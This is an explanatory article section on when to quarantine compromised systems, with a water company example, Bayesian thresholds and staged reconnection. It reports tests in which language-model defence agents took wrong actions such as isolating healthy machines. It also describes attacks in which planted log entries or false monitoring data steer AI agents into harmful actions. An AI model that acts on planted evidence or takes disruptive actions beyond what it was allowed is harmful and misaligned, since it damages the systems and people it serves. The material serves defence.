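Most raw alerts should not trigger a quarantine. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 percent, or roughly two to 13 a day, came from true attacks. With p at 0.0001, cutting a link in the water company's example would lose almost the full 5 units each time.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the action. *Building a Robust Risk-Based Access Control System to Combat Ransomware's Capability* (2026) scores a defence by adding 10 points for each attack it blocks, and subtracting 50 for each one it misses and 1 for each false block. With those weights, blocking scores better than not blocking when p is above 1/61, or about 1.6 percent. That threshold may be reasonable for denying a program access to a file, but in the example, stopping the hospital's water supply is better than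 doing nothing only when p is above 50 percent.

Language models may act too readily. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models, all since superseded, on 40 simulated incidents each. When the models acted, they identified the real threat, but in 45 to 82.5 percent of incidents, depending on the model, they also took at least one wrong action, such as isolating a healthy machine. GPT-5.2 acted in every incident, on average at about the fourth of 15 steps, and made the most mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and made the fewest, but took no containment action in 37.5 percent of incidents.

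Some false alarms are predictable. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, imagine a defence agent that sees files being renamed in bulk on an important server, assumes ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming is part of an approved data migration, and the isolation interrupts a service that customers use. To prevent this, they propose specifying in advance which systems, times, types of data and actions an agent may handle. The agent could only make recommendations during a migration, or when it can't tell whether one is under way. The proposal is sensible, but they worked through imagined scenarios and did not measure how a real security team performed with it.

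### Quarantines triggered by an attacker

An attacker who can't break into a hospital's water supply might try to trick the defender into switching it off. The attacker only has to create convincing evidence of a compromise, for example by planting false entries in a log that a defence agent reads. In Barnes's tests, the models used a detail, such as the name of a healthy machine, from the most effective kind of planted text in 15 to 25 percent of incidents.

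Planted evidence can trigger a quarantine, and it can also lead AI agents to compromise the systems they manage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack that did this by giving false monitoring data to agents managing computer clusters. Filtering the data by its structure blocked the attack without hurting the agents' normal performance. Operators can also require evidence from a second source that the suspect device cannot write to, such as a flow meter on a separate network.

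Since an attacker may be able to manipulate p, the operator should consider what each action would cost if nothing were wrong. In the example, false evidence about class B could at most make the company cut a link, at a cost of 5, while false evidence of a shared credential could make it stop class A outside the north, at a cost of 20. The company could let software cut links automatically but require two people to approve a stop. Kang and colleagues recommend dual approval for automated actions that affect identities or customer-facing services. The second approval takes time, so the software should cut the link in the meantime.

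After several false alarms, operators may want to exempt important devices from quarantine altogether. Microsoft allows customers to exempt accounts, devices and addresses but advises against it. Attackers can exploit careless exemptions. In the detection rules examined by *The Exclusion Ratchet*, an attacker could satisfy 64.1 percent of the exceptions based on file paths with no extra effort, for instance by giving a malicious file the right name. The water company should exempt the hospital's controllers from automatic stops but not from link cuts.

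### When a quarantine order expires

Both p and c change during a quarantine, so each order should have an expiry time, and someone has to repeat the calculation by then. Microsoft limits how long its automatic workstation isolation lasts so that a mistake does not keep an employee offline indefinitely. Staff can also release the device earlier.

Automatic release is dangerous if nobody has removed the intruder, who can just wait for the order to expire. The operator should compare the gains to decide what happens on expiry. If the order stopping class A in the north expired and the controllers were fully reconnected, the company would lose the whole gain of 80. If they restarted with their command link still cut, it would lose only 5, so that is a better default when no one responds to the reminder. An order with a gain of 1.4 can be allowed to lapse.

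### Reconnecting in stages

The operator should clean and check shared dependencies before reconnecting the cells that use them. If the operator repairs its controllers but leaves the intruder in the update server, the first update could compromise them all again. The operator should also replace any credentials the intruder may have stolen. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent AI systems, says a complete defence should specify what it can still revoke, roll back or repair, and how the system confirms that protection is restored.

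The cells least likely to be compromised come next, followed by the ones the operator has had to rebuild. Within each cell, the company can restore functions one at a time. A stopped controller would first run on fixed rules without its command link, then send readings out, then accept commands from staff. The AI model would regain control of the pumps last, after staff compared its proposed settings with those of the fixed rules.

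A test before reconnection is useful only if it finds most of the remaining compromises. Suppose staff rebuild a class A cell and think there is still a 20 percent chance that the intruder is in it. They run a test that detects the intruder 90 percent of the time and never fails a clean cell. If the cell passes, the chance falls to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.8), or 2.4 percent. This is below the 6.25 percent threshold for cutting the link, so the company can reconnect the cell. If the test detected the intruder only 60 percent of the time, a pass would leave a 9.1 percent chance, and the link should stay cut.

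The company should also practise reversing its quarantines. If a rehearsal fails or recovery takes longer than planned, Kang and colleagues would suspend an agent's authority to quarantine automatically until a new test succeeds.

After the first cell has run normally for long enough, the company can reconnect the others in growing groups. If a rebuilt cell becomes compromised again, the staff have probably missed a shared dependency. They should stop reconnecting cells, raise p for every cell that relies on the same services, and cut those links again until they find the cause.
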